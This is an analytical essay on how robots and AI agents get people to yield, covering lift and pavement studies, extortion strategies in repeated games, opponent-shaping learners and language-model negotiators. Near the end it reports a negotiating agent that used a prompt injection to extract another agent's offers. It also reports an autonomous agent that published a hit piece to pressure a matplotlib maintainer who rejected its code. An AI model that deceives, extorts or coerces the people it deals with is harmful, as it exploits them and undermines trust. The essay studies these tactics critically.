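*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these studies to the game of chicken, which it used as its model. In a video filmed from the participant's viewpoint, someone with heavy shopping calls a small lift. A delivery robot then arrives, but the lift has room for only one of them. The 335 participants chose who should go first, and anyone who ended up waiting had to sit in front of the screen for 30 seconds.

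Participants first read either that the robot would give priority to humans or that it would not always do so and behaved "in a dominant manner". They then went through the situation twice. The first time, the robot said nothing. The second time, it either asked politely or said "Let me go first!", and in both cases it added that the food was getting cold. The table shows how many participants chose to let it go first.

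| What participants had read | What the robot did | Silent robot | Robot that spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It gives way** | Waited | 38% | 68% (polite) |
| **It gives way** | Waited | 34% | 50% (command) |
| **It gives way** | Went first | 34% | 62% (polite) |
| **It gives way** | Went first | 34% | 56% (command) |
| **It may not give way** | Went first | 48% | 83% (polite) |
| **It may not give way** | Went first | 40% | 65% (command) |

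Speaking seems to help a good deal, though the silent round always came first, so some of the rise may come from repetition.

Babel and colleagues were too pessimistic in concluding that politeness made the robot more acceptable but not more effective. They based this on the lack of a statistically significant difference in any of the three comparisons between the polite request and the command, but all three favored the polite request, which averaged 71% against 57% for the command. With roughly 170 people on each side, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

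Expecting a dominant robot raised average compliance from 59% to 74%, almost the same effect as politeness had, although they also concluded that expectations matter more than the wording. The game of chicken explains the increase without any change in how people regard robots. If the robot is going to take the lift anyway, people gain nothing by refusing. With a two-sentence written warning, the robot's operator made the kind of visible commitment Schelling described.

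Participants said they would yield more often to a human courier who behaved the same way. When the courier gave an order and unexpectedly went first, for example, the figure was 76%, against 56% for the robot. They only imagined the courier, so the comparison is loose. Babel and colleagues suggest that society may need to grant service robots a higher status, perhaps as stand-ins for people. But a stand-in for a customer would ordinarily take the customer's place in the queue, and this robot arrived after the person who had called the lift. People who put themselves first may just be treating the robot as they would a stranger who arrived after them.

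### A shorter robot gets more help

A robot's body can also affect what people do for it. For *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) built a wheeled service table from stackable parts so that they could change only its height. Forty-four students did a short computer task, were told that the experiment was over and sat waiting for their course credit. An experimenter then drove the table in by remote control and stopped it 110 centimetres away. A tablet on the table showed an invitation to answer 300 more questions, with the option to stop after every 25.

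Half of the students encountered a table 95 centimetres tall, and half encountered one 132 centimetres tall. Similar numbers picked up the tablet (17 of 22 with the short table and 15 of 22 with the tall one), but students in the short-table group answered 133 questions on average, compared with 81 in the other group. The short table also caused less discomfort (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale). Among humans, by contrast, taller people tend to get their way.

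The evidence is thin. Faber and colleagues report both differences at p = 0.05, but the test statistics they give correspond to p-values slightly above that. More importantly, the students were doing the robot a favour rather than giving up their place. Someone who feels uneasy near a tall robot may do less for it but move out of its way faster. A company that wanted people to move might therefore choose a taller robot, even if a shorter one is better at getting help.

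### Why compliance is a poor measure of success

Most of these experiments count a strategy as effective if people comply, whether they step aside because the request is reasonable or because they are surprised, embarrassed or afraid.

The lift experiment shows that compliance rates can hide people's annoyance with a robot. Among people who expected the robot to give way, some had seen it take the lift in the first round and others had seen it wait. In the second round, an average of 59% in both groups let it go first, so jumping the queue had not reduced compliance. But people accepted the robot less when it went first, and the most annoyed were those who had refused to wait and lost the lift anyway. After a polite request, they averaged 5.60 on a scale of reactance, meaning anger and an urge to resist, against 2.43 for people who had agreed to wait. They averaged 5.48 after a command, so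 politeness did not reduce their reactance.

A robot's compliance rate can rise because people dislike it. Suppose 100 residents use a lift, and 60 let the robot go first while 40 refuse. If 20 of those who refuse get tired of arguing and start taking the stairs, 60 of the remaining 80 yield, and the compliance rate rises from 60% to 75% without anybody becoming more willing. A building manager who saw only that figure would think the robot was doing better. To find out whether it was, the manager would also have to count the people who had switched to the stairs and ask those who yielded whether they minded.

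None of the one-off experiments could detect such avoidance, and even the six-round study gave people no other route to take.

### On the pavement

Delivery robots create the same conflict on public pavements, where most of the people who make room for them are not their customers. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) find in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* that such robots are in effect "granted passage" by the practical work of the people around them. Marohn sorted pedestrians' reactions to autonomous robots by size, from a slight change of path to a large detour or a complete stop, and found that narrower pavements often led to bigger changes.

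Both findings fit the behavior of walkers who let a robot pass when they could have gone first. They also mean that a robot's smooth progress down a street doesn't show that it is considerate, since people may be moving out of its way. Robots still have difficulty in busy places. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) uses the navigational "troubles" of cleaning robots in a major airport to study how such robots deal with people.

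A small change of path is easy for most pedestrians, but not for all. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide on a pavement 1.5 metres wide. They can pass with 20 centimetres to spare, but not where a rubbish bin takes up 30. Someone on foot can step off the kerb and lose a second or two. If the nearest dropped kerb is 20 metres back, a wheelchair user moving at 1 metre per second would lose 40 seconds going back to it and returning along the road, among cars.

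Stopping does not help either. A car can yield to a pedestrian by stopping, but a robot stopped on a narrow pavement is still in the way. It has to reverse or pull into a gap, as Thomas's robot does at a door. A delivery robot that halts whenever it detects a person could have a perfect safety record and still force wheelchair users to turn back.

Spoken requests, like the warnings suggested for cars in crowds, do little for deaf people, and a blind person may hear one without knowing which side is clear. Babel and colleagues recommend that a robot in a crowded place first check whether a person has the space, time and physical ability to move. In the lift study, they call for safeguards for older adults who need the lift and for people who cannot stand for long. They also suggest that people should perhaps always be free to refuse without fear of consequences such as shame.

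Another of the 2021 recommendations conflicts with that concern. Babel and colleagues suggest that a robot might start politely and become more assertive if the person doesn't move. But as with the vehicle edging through a crowd, the people still in the way after the first request are more likely to be unable to move, so the firmest message would go to them. Cameras cannot reliably detect a bad hip or poor hearing either, so a robot that backs up when its first request fails would be safer than one that tries to work out who deserves a second request. Some people would take advantage of this, and some deliveries would be late.

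## Learning agents that discover how to extract concessions

An engineer chose how long Thomas's robot waits at a doorway before it tries again, but an agent can also learn to press people without anyone writing such a rule. If training rewards an agent only for its own results, it learns to do more of what makes others give way, because that earns more reward. How much it can gain depends on how much a player can extract from a partner who is also trying to do well. In 2012, two researchers showed that in repeated games a player can extract more than most game theorists had assumed.

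### A rule for taking the larger share

William Press, a computer scientist, and Freeman Dyson, a physicist, studied repeated play of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to defect although both would do better by cooperating. These are the usual payoffs, with the first player's score first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
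| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players who meet once and care only about their own scores both defect and get 1 point each. If they meet repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Its success in computer tournaments encouraged the view that fair strategies do best.

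Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force an unequal split. Their extortion strategies hold the two players' long-run average scores to the rule

(my score − 1) = k × (your score − 1)

where 1 is the payoff when both defect. With k = 3, the extorter gains three points above that level for every point the partner gains. The extorter has to remember only the last round, and one strategy that works for k = 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

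- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if the extorter cooperated and the partner defected
- 7/26 if the extorter defected and the partner cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Against a partner who always cooperates, this extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 points per round, and the partner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or about 1.91. The partner would have averaged 3 against a fair player. But a partner who always defects against the extorter averages only 1, so always cooperating is still the best reply.

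The rule holds whatever the partner does. For the four outcomes in the list, (the extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (the partner's payoff − 1) equals −4, −13, +7 and 0. Divided by 26, these values are exactly the changes in the extorter's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. After both cooperate, for example, it falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. Over a long game, the extorter switches into cooperation about as often as out of it, so these changes average zero. The original expression must then average zero too, which is the rule. The partner can affect how often each outcome occurs but can't change that average. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory doesn't help the partner.

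A partner who learns by trial and error is especially easy to extort. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that played against an extorter with k = 5 and kept making small changes to raise its own score. In all ten runs they show, the partner ended up with 1.59 points to the extorter's 3.94, as the extorter wanted. A partner who realises that the extorter might change its strategy can try refusing, which lowers both scores, in the hope of better terms. The extorter can make refusing pointless by fixing its strategy and no longer reconsidering it, which is the kind of commitment Schelling described.

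The discovery of extortion strategies began with an automatic search. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Press recalls that his search program kept crashing because it was written on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. The strategies that crashed it were the first examples of the class that includes extortion. Press needed Dyson's algebra to understand them, but a program searching only for high scores could find such strategies without it.

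### Extortion in chicken

Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, a bachelor's thesis, worked out the same strategies for chicken. In that version, both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. A player who always yields is sure of at least 2, so the rule measures gains from 2 instead of 1. With k = 10, it produces these average scores:

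| | Extorter | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner always yields** | 6.88 | 2.49 |
| **Partner never yields** | 0.53 | 1.85 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, giving in is the partner's best reply, but in this game the partner can retaliate much more effectively. If the partner never yields, it loses 0.64 points while the extorter loses 6.35, and the partner finishes ahead. Roemheld notes that an extorter can prevent this by using the crash payoff as the baseline for measuring gains, which limits k to 3.5. At that limit, the strategy amounts to always going ahead.

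Extortion therefore adds less to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma gives the partner no reason to cooperate, so extracting more takes a careful mixture of reward and punishment. In chicken, never yielding is enough. Against a partner who gives in, it earns 7 points, slightly more than the extortion strategy does, and a learning agent could discover this very quickly. The crash in Roemheld's game is also mild, only 2 points worse than yielding to someone who goes ahead, whereas a pedestrian who might be badly hurt can't risk retaliating.

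But extorters do badly against each other. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) modelled populations whose members copy successful strategies. Two extorters who meet in the prisoner's dilemma earn only the payoff for mutual defection, so more cooperative strategies can spread among them. Extortion lasted in small populations, where beating your partner matters more, but generosity did better in large ones. The researchers report that the result extends to the snowdrift game, which has the same payoff ranking as chicken. This offers little protection to people who share a street with a fleet of vehicles, since the fleet's owner can program them to cooperate with each other and extort everyone else.

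### When a program extorts people

People don't always do what maximises their score. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program. The students did not know that their partner was a program or how long the game would last. Half of them faced extorters, the strongest of which enforced the rule with k = 3. The other half faced generous programs, which never aim to earn more than their partners. The strongest of these enforced

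(3 − my score) = 3 × (3 − your score)

so it lost three points for every point its partner fell short of 3. Against every program, a student would have earned most by always cooperating.

The extorters outscored the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorters. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with generous programs and 34.2% of rounds with extorters. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated.

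For every cent a student gave up by cooperating less, the strongest extorter lost about 2.6 cents, close to the 3 that its rule implies. Punishing a greedier extorter therefore takes a smaller sacrifice, because the extorter loses k points for each point its partner gives up. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. But they may also have cooperated less because 60 rounds were too few to learn how a partner that acts partly at random responds to cooperation.

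Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, separated these explanations. They used the strongest extorter and the strongest generous program from the earlier experiment with 256 students, and varied both the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a program. The table shows which program earned more:

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
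|---|---|---|
| **Students not told** | Generous | Generous |
| **Students told** | No clear difference | Extorter |

Students who knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds cooperated with the extortionate program 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. That program averaged 2.94 points a round, while the generous program averaged 2.26. Each program's strategy fixes how its average score relates to the student's, which implies that students scored about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one.

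Neither more time nor knowing about the program was enough by itself. With more time, people could learn that cooperating benefited them, but those who thought they might be facing a person still resisted. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. That would fit experiments by Karpus and colleagues, in which Americans felt little guilt about exploiting an AI agent. People who don't expect fairness from a machine may be more willing both to exploit it and to let it exploit them.

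Extortion's success was also more limited than it looks. The extorter averaged 2.94, slightly less than the 3 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation, although its average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. Its wide lead over the generous program was due to that program's low score. Students cooperated with the generous program only 65% of the time, and its rule made it bear most of the loss.

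Still, people know that a robotaxi or delivery robot is a machine, and they may encounter it hundreds of times in daily use. This resembles the one condition in which extortion won. Both experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, and refusing cost players a few cents. I expect people would give in sooner if refusing meant risking a collision.

### When people extort each other

People find extortion strategies for themselves when conditions favour extortion. In D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, one player decided whether to trust a second, who could cooperate or take advantage. Trusting was worthwhile as long as the second player cooperated more than a quarter of the time, which left the second player room to cheat fairly often.

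Whether this worked depended on what the first player could see. When first players saw how often the second player had cooperated in the past, 10 of 29 second players earned more than they would have by always cooperating. When second players instead chose a fixed frequency of cooperation in advance for a computer to carry out, 17 of 29 did, and the most common choice was 75%. When first players saw only the last action, no second player did so in either version. With a visible record, a player can show that they cooperate just often enough to be worth dealing with. A fleet of identical vehicles also builds up such a record.

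Power and rewards matter too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, stronger players earned 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they did not, while extortion sent their partners' earnings from 22.1 cents down to 16.1. D'Arcangelo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people used extortion only when they got an extra reward for earning more than their opponent. A company gives a negotiating agent the same kind of reward when it trains the agent to beat the other side rather than to get a good result.

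### Learning to change what another learner learns

Press and Dyson's extorter follows a fixed strategy and lets its partner adapt. In opponent shaping, the agent also learns, and it accounts for how its actions change what other learners will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

Let a be a number that controls one agent's behaviour and b the number that controls the other's. Write V for the first agent's average score and W for the second's. An ordinary learner repeatedly moves a in whichever direction raises V, treating b as fixed:

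change in a = δ × ∂V/∂a

where δ is the size of the step. LOLA assumes that the other agent learns in this ordinary way, so that b is about to change by η × ∂W/∂b. It adds a term for the effect of a on that change:

change in a = δ × [∂V/∂a + η × (∂V/∂b) × (∂²W/∂a∂b)]

The last factor measures how changing a would alter the direction in which the other agent learns. The factor before it measures how much the first agent gains or loses when b changes.

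In chicken, this extra term always pushes the shaper towards going ahead more often, whatever the other agent is doing. In the first payoff table, going first is worth +1, waiting for the other −1 and a crash −10. If a and b are the two agents' probabilities of going ahead, then V = a − b − 10ab and W = b − a − 10ab. The ordinary part of the first agent's step is 1 − 10b. The added part is η × (−1 − 10a) × (−10), or η × (10 + 100a), which is always positive.

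Suppose a shaper meets an ordinary learner at the mixed equilibrium, where each goes ahead 10% of the time and averages −0.1. The ordinary part of each agent's learning step is zero there, but the shaper's added term makes it go ahead slightly more often. The ordinary learner then does better by yielding more, which makes going ahead still more attractive to the shaper. Eventually the shaper always goes ahead and scores +1, while the learner always waits and scores −1. If both were ordinary learners, which one yielded would depend on chance.

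Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Two ordinary learners** | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| **Shaper and ordinary learner** | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| **Two shapers** | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The shaper took a larger share than the ordinary learner, and Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as a way to exploit such learners. But the ordinary learner also did better than it would have against another ordinary learner, because the shaper led it away from constant defection. When two shapers played each other, they mostly learned tit-for-tat. Shaping can therefore help both sides when both can gain from cooperating. In the chicken example, however, the only joint gain is avoiding the occasional crash, and the learner's score falls from −0.1 to −1.

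These were all contests between programs, and in the basic method agents read each other's parameters directly. Shaping worked less well when they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour. In a game where agents should leave each other's coloured coins alone, about 80% of the coins that shapers picked up were their own colour when they could read the parameters, compared with about 60% when they relied on estimates. An agent that tried to shape a person would have to estimate both how the person behaves and how the person learns.

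### Two shapers that each expect the other to yield

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents are trying to shape each other's learning. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) showed that both can then lose, and called the behaviour "arrogant".

Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions. For them to move together, one has to pedal backwards, but both find pedalling forwards easier. If the riders push with forces x and y, the first has a loss of (x + y)² − 2x and the second (x + y)² − 2y. Ordinary learners can settle wherever x + y = 1, and if they push equally, each has a loss of 0. Two shapers push harder, because each expects this to make the other ease off. With a learning rate of 0.1 and equal starting forces, they settle at x + y = 4/3, and each has a loss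 of about 0.44.

In chicken, the result can be much worse. Suppose both shapers already go ahead every time, so they always crash. The ordinary part of each step is 1 − 10 = −9, which would make them back off. But if each assumes that the other learns at a rate of η = 0.1, the added term is +11, which outweighs the −9. Each expects the other to cut its chance of going ahead from 100% to 10% at the next step, so neither backs off and they keep crashing. If they assumed a learning rate below about 0.08, both would start to yield.

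Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, reduces the added term when it conflicts with a more cautious learning step or when the agents are close to settling. In the cautious step, an agent predicts the other's next move but doesn't try to change it. Used alone, this step mostly led to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA and always did better on the tandem.

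In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) instead corrected the false assumption by training a pair of learning rules to predict each other's steps correctly. Their method worked over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA, and it was the only one they tested that consistently reached the fair division in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. But they also proved that correct predictions do not guarantee that agents will stay at a stable outcome once they reach it, so mistaken beliefs about the other side are not the whole problem.

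Another method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, makes no assumption about how the opponent learns and treats shaping itself as the thing to learn. *LOQA* (2024) extends this work to opponents that learn by estimating the value of each action. These methods make shaping more stable or more widely usable, but they aren't designed to protect a simple learner from a shaper. The fixes for arrogance mainly help shapers deal with each other.

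### Learning to influence people

Robots that influence people usually need a model of how people respond, and the 2016 Berkeley planner used a fixed one. Ghose and colleagues' review describes two newer approaches. In one, a robot interacts with people repeatedly, infers their general strategies from their behavior, and uses those inferences to influence them. In the other, offline reinforcement learning, a robot learns from recorded interactions, without experimenting on people during training.

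A robot that learns from repeated encounters can find out how its behaviour in one affects the next. It might learn, for example, that a driver starts braking earlier after the robot has twice refused to let them in. The best evidence with real people comes from Sagheb and colleagues, whose planner accounted for such changes and kept its influence for longer. But they built it to influence people, so their experiments don't show that an agent rewarded only for its own progress would discover the same tactics.

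An agent could learn a tactic from recorded data even if nobody in the recordings used the whole tactic. For example, a log of human driving might show that 70% of drivers slow down when a car in the next lane edges towards them. Other parts of the log might show that cars that pull out in front of a slowing driver save 2 seconds, while cars that find no gap lose 1 second. A learning algorithm can combine these parts to estimate that edging over saves an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 seconds compared with staying in lane, so it learns to edge over and then pull out. If the reward leaves out the other driver's time, nothing in the training penalizes this tactic.

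The log is also less reliable than that sum suggests. It records how people respond to an occasional pushy driver, not to thousands of vehicles doing the same thing. Drivers might stop slowing down once they got used to the tactic. If a company retrained its software on new recordings, it would pick up this change, and drivers would then adapt to the new version. Foerster and colleagues give fleets of autonomous cars as an example of this kind of batch training.

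The time span that training takes into account then makes a large difference. Suppose a fleet refuses to yield for a month. It loses 2 seconds per encounter in standoffs, but drivers learn to give way, which saves it 1 second per encounter for the next 11 months. An agent trained on each month's results separately would have no reason to start refusing. If the number of encounters is the same each month, the fleet saves 11 seconds over the rest of the year for every 2 it loses in the first month, so an agent trained on the whole year's results would learn to be stubborn first.

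## Language-model agents that bargain with people or put pressure on them

Stubbornness can also be an advantage in a negotiation, where the cautious party is the one more afraid of ending up with no deal. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Agents built on language models can haggle with anybody in ordinary prose.

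### A seller who is afraid of losing the sale

Suppose someone is selling a bicycle and won't take less than $400 for it. A dealer's agent can pay up to $500. Any price in between benefits both sides, so they are bargaining over a surplus of $100. The seller needs cash this week and will accept a gain of $30 rather than risk getting nothing. If the agent detects this, it offers $430 and never goes higher. The seller accepts, and the dealer keeps $70 of the surplus.

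If the chance that the agent walks away is below 40%, the seller earns more on average by holding out for an even split than by accepting. At 40%, holding out is worth 60% of $50, or $30, the same as accepting. If the seller dislikes risk, so that satisfaction grows only with the square root of the money, the limit falls to about 23%, and a smaller risk of losing the sale is enough to make accepting the better choice.

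The dealer buys hundreds of bicycles and will hardly notice losing one, while the seller has only this one to sell. This weakens the seller's bargaining position, even though a failed deal would cost the dealer $70 and the seller only $30.

The agent's ability to detect caution matters as much as its firmness. Suppose it is dividing a $100 surplus with each seller, and half of all sellers will settle for $30 while the other half walk away from anything below $50. If the agent can't tell them apart, it does best by offering everyone an even split, which leaves it $50 per seller. Offering everyone $30 would leave it $70 from half of them and nothing from the rest, an average of $35. The firm sellers therefore unknowingly protect the cautious ones. If the agent can tell them apart, it keeps $70 from the cautious sellers and $50 from the firm ones, an average of $60, and the extra $10 comes entirely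 from the cautious sellers.

### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bargain over deals with several terms. Agents that received information about their partner's preferences understood them accurately and early, but did not reliably get better deals. They often responded to what the partner wanted without getting what mattered most to their own side. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

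An agent like this might notice that the bicycle seller is anxious and still pay $450. However, exploiting fear of a failed deal is simpler than trading one term against another, because the agent only has to stop raising its offer.

Training can also supply the missing skill. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that researchers trained without opponent shaping, rewarding it only for its own economic gains in two-party negotiations. The model progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and obtained more than twice the surplus of leading general-purpose models, including a version of GPT-5.4.

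Without such training, the model often bargains timidly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, agents based on the older model GPT-4o, and statistical agents built for the task. The statistical agents captured the most surplus. The language models could match people's results, but they tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted, while people stayed closer to fair exchanges.

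*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews further evidence of this timidity. Schneider and others found that people could easily exploit models through persistence and adversarial prompts, and Qian and others found that models gave in on trades where a person would have held out. When a model represents someone, its timidity gets that person a worse deal.

Even so, handing over the negotiation can help. The same review cites a study by Zhu and others with more than 200 participants. They preferred an adviser that left them in control, but got better results when an agent negotiated for them. A bicycle seller who is afraid of losing the sale might benefit from using an agent told to refuse anything below $450, provided the agent follows that instruction.

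### Friendly and forceful agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of bargaining styles so far, a competition in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for 451 agents. The agents negotiated with each other 180,098 times. Some rounds were about a single price, such as that of a used chair. Others covered rental or employment contracts, where both sides could gain by trading one term for another.

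The researchers used a language model to score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals reached** | More | Fewer |
| **Points per completed contract** | Fewer | More |
| **Points in contracts, counting failures** | More | No clear effect |
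| **Value claimed on price, counting failures** | More | More |
| **Other side's satisfaction** | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents did well because they closed more deals, even though they got less from each one. MIT Sloan's account of the study emphasises how other agents walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics, so it struggled to claim value. But that agent was an extreme case. In price negotiations, dominant agents generally claimed more value, even when the researchers counted negotiations that ended without a deal.

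The rewards of dominance also depend on how easily the other side can leave. Suppose a friendly agent closes 90% of its deals and keeps 45 points from each, while a forceful one closes 65% and keeps 60. The friendly agent averages 40.5 points per negotiation and the forceful one 39. If the forceful agent instead meets people who are afraid to walk away and closes 85% of its deals, its average rises to 51. The programs in the competition had no housing or income at stake, so they could walk away more easily than many people can, and the results may understate how well forceful agents would do against a worried tenant.

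A warm agent may still bargain hard. MIT Sloan describes another successful entry, "Therapist 2.0", whose instructions were to put building rapport above everything else, but also to use what it learned from listening to "get every drop of value". An agent can use friendly conversation to find out, for example, which bicycle seller will accept $30.

The satisfaction scores came from AI models too. In a separate check, such scores correlated fairly well with people's own ratings (r = 0.576), but they don't directly measure how people feel after bargaining with these agents.

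### People with the weaker agent

If both sides use agents, the side with the better agent may get the better price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded in an office marketplace without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

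The researchers ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, they randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

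The people who lost out did not notice. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06 on a fairness scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

Exploitation is harder to notice in bargaining than in driving. A driver knows when an automated car keeps cutting them off, and can learn to stand firm. But someone whose agent pays $2 too much sees only a price that seems reasonable, so they have no reason to complain or find a better agent.

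Telling an agent to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' asking prices. This does not contradict the larger competition, because an experiment with 69 people could easily miss a modest effect. Agents told to be aggressive sold items for about $6 more each, but almost all of that difference came from higher asking prices. Those prices may have worked as strong opening offers, or the items may have been worth more.

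Other work also suggests that more capable agents get better results, though the size of the advantage varies. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, the researcher Pei warns that stronger agents can exploit weaker ones. In retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were evenly matched with the seller's. One buyer's agent ignored a $500 budget and bought an iPhone for $900.

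*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that capability affected both how much surplus agents realised and how reliably they avoided contracts that made no sense for their own side. An agent that accepts such a contract leaves its owner worse off than no deal would, whereas a player who swerves in the game of chicken at least avoids a crash.

### Refusing, lying and threatening

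An agent that never offers more than $430 for the bicycle is bargaining hard. It has the right not to buy, and a seller who refuses still has the bicycle. The seller may resent the offer, and the agent may have taken advantage of the seller's anxiety, but it threatens only to withhold a benefit.

If the agent invents a rival seller who will take $420, it deceives the seller it is bargaining with. The false offer makes refusing seem riskier than it is, and it stops working once the seller finds out.

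If the agent instead says it will report the bicycle as stolen unless the seller accepts, it is threatening to do something it has no right to do. A seller who refuses ends up worse off than if the agent had never got in touch. Being honest about what it will do doesn't make the threat acceptable, since the threat works best when the agent means it.

One agent in the competition profited from deception by putting a prompt injection, text that another model mistakes for an instruction, in its messages. The text asked the other agent to list its offers from opening to final, and promised that the answer "will not be visible to me". According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the deceptive agent was one of the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction. A person would be less likely to fall for that message, but inventing a rival seller might work on anyone.

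In Project Deal, an employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. While haggling over the folding bike, it pleaded poverty and complained about the holes in its boots, and the seller's agent came down from $75 to $65. Nobody in that office would have believed the cowboy's story, but a stranger might well believe a more ordinary tale of hardship.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

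In February 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh by attacking his reputation. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes from outsiders go into a project. His account begins with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), published on The Shamblog.

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to act online. It submitted a change meant to make matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code. The maintainers had also set this task aside to help new programmers learn.

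The agent responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh's character and motives. It linked to the post in the project's discussion and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder."

It got no concession. In a second post, Shambaugh explained that the maintainers had since decided the speed improvement was too fragile and too dependent on particular machines to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

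The attack was also poor strategy. A threat gives someone a reason to yield because yielding prevents the harm, but the agent published its post before Shambaugh could prevent it. Giving in could only have prevented further attacks or perhaps won a retraction. An agent better at coercion would have sent him the draft privately with a demand. Still, the post might influence the next volunteer who has read about it and has to reject an agent's code.

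The damage was real enough to make that a concern. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. Shambaugh spent hours writing a reply the same day, and reports having been unusually well prepared because he understood such agents well and had little personal information online. The agent had far less to lose, since its operator was anonymous and could replace a disgraced account with a new one.

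The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had usually answered the agent's questions about comments with instructions like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

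The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" if it was right. It contained no instruction to attack anybody. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Activity records on The Shamblog show that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could still have given a brief instruction. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that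 an owner could easily prompt one to do it.

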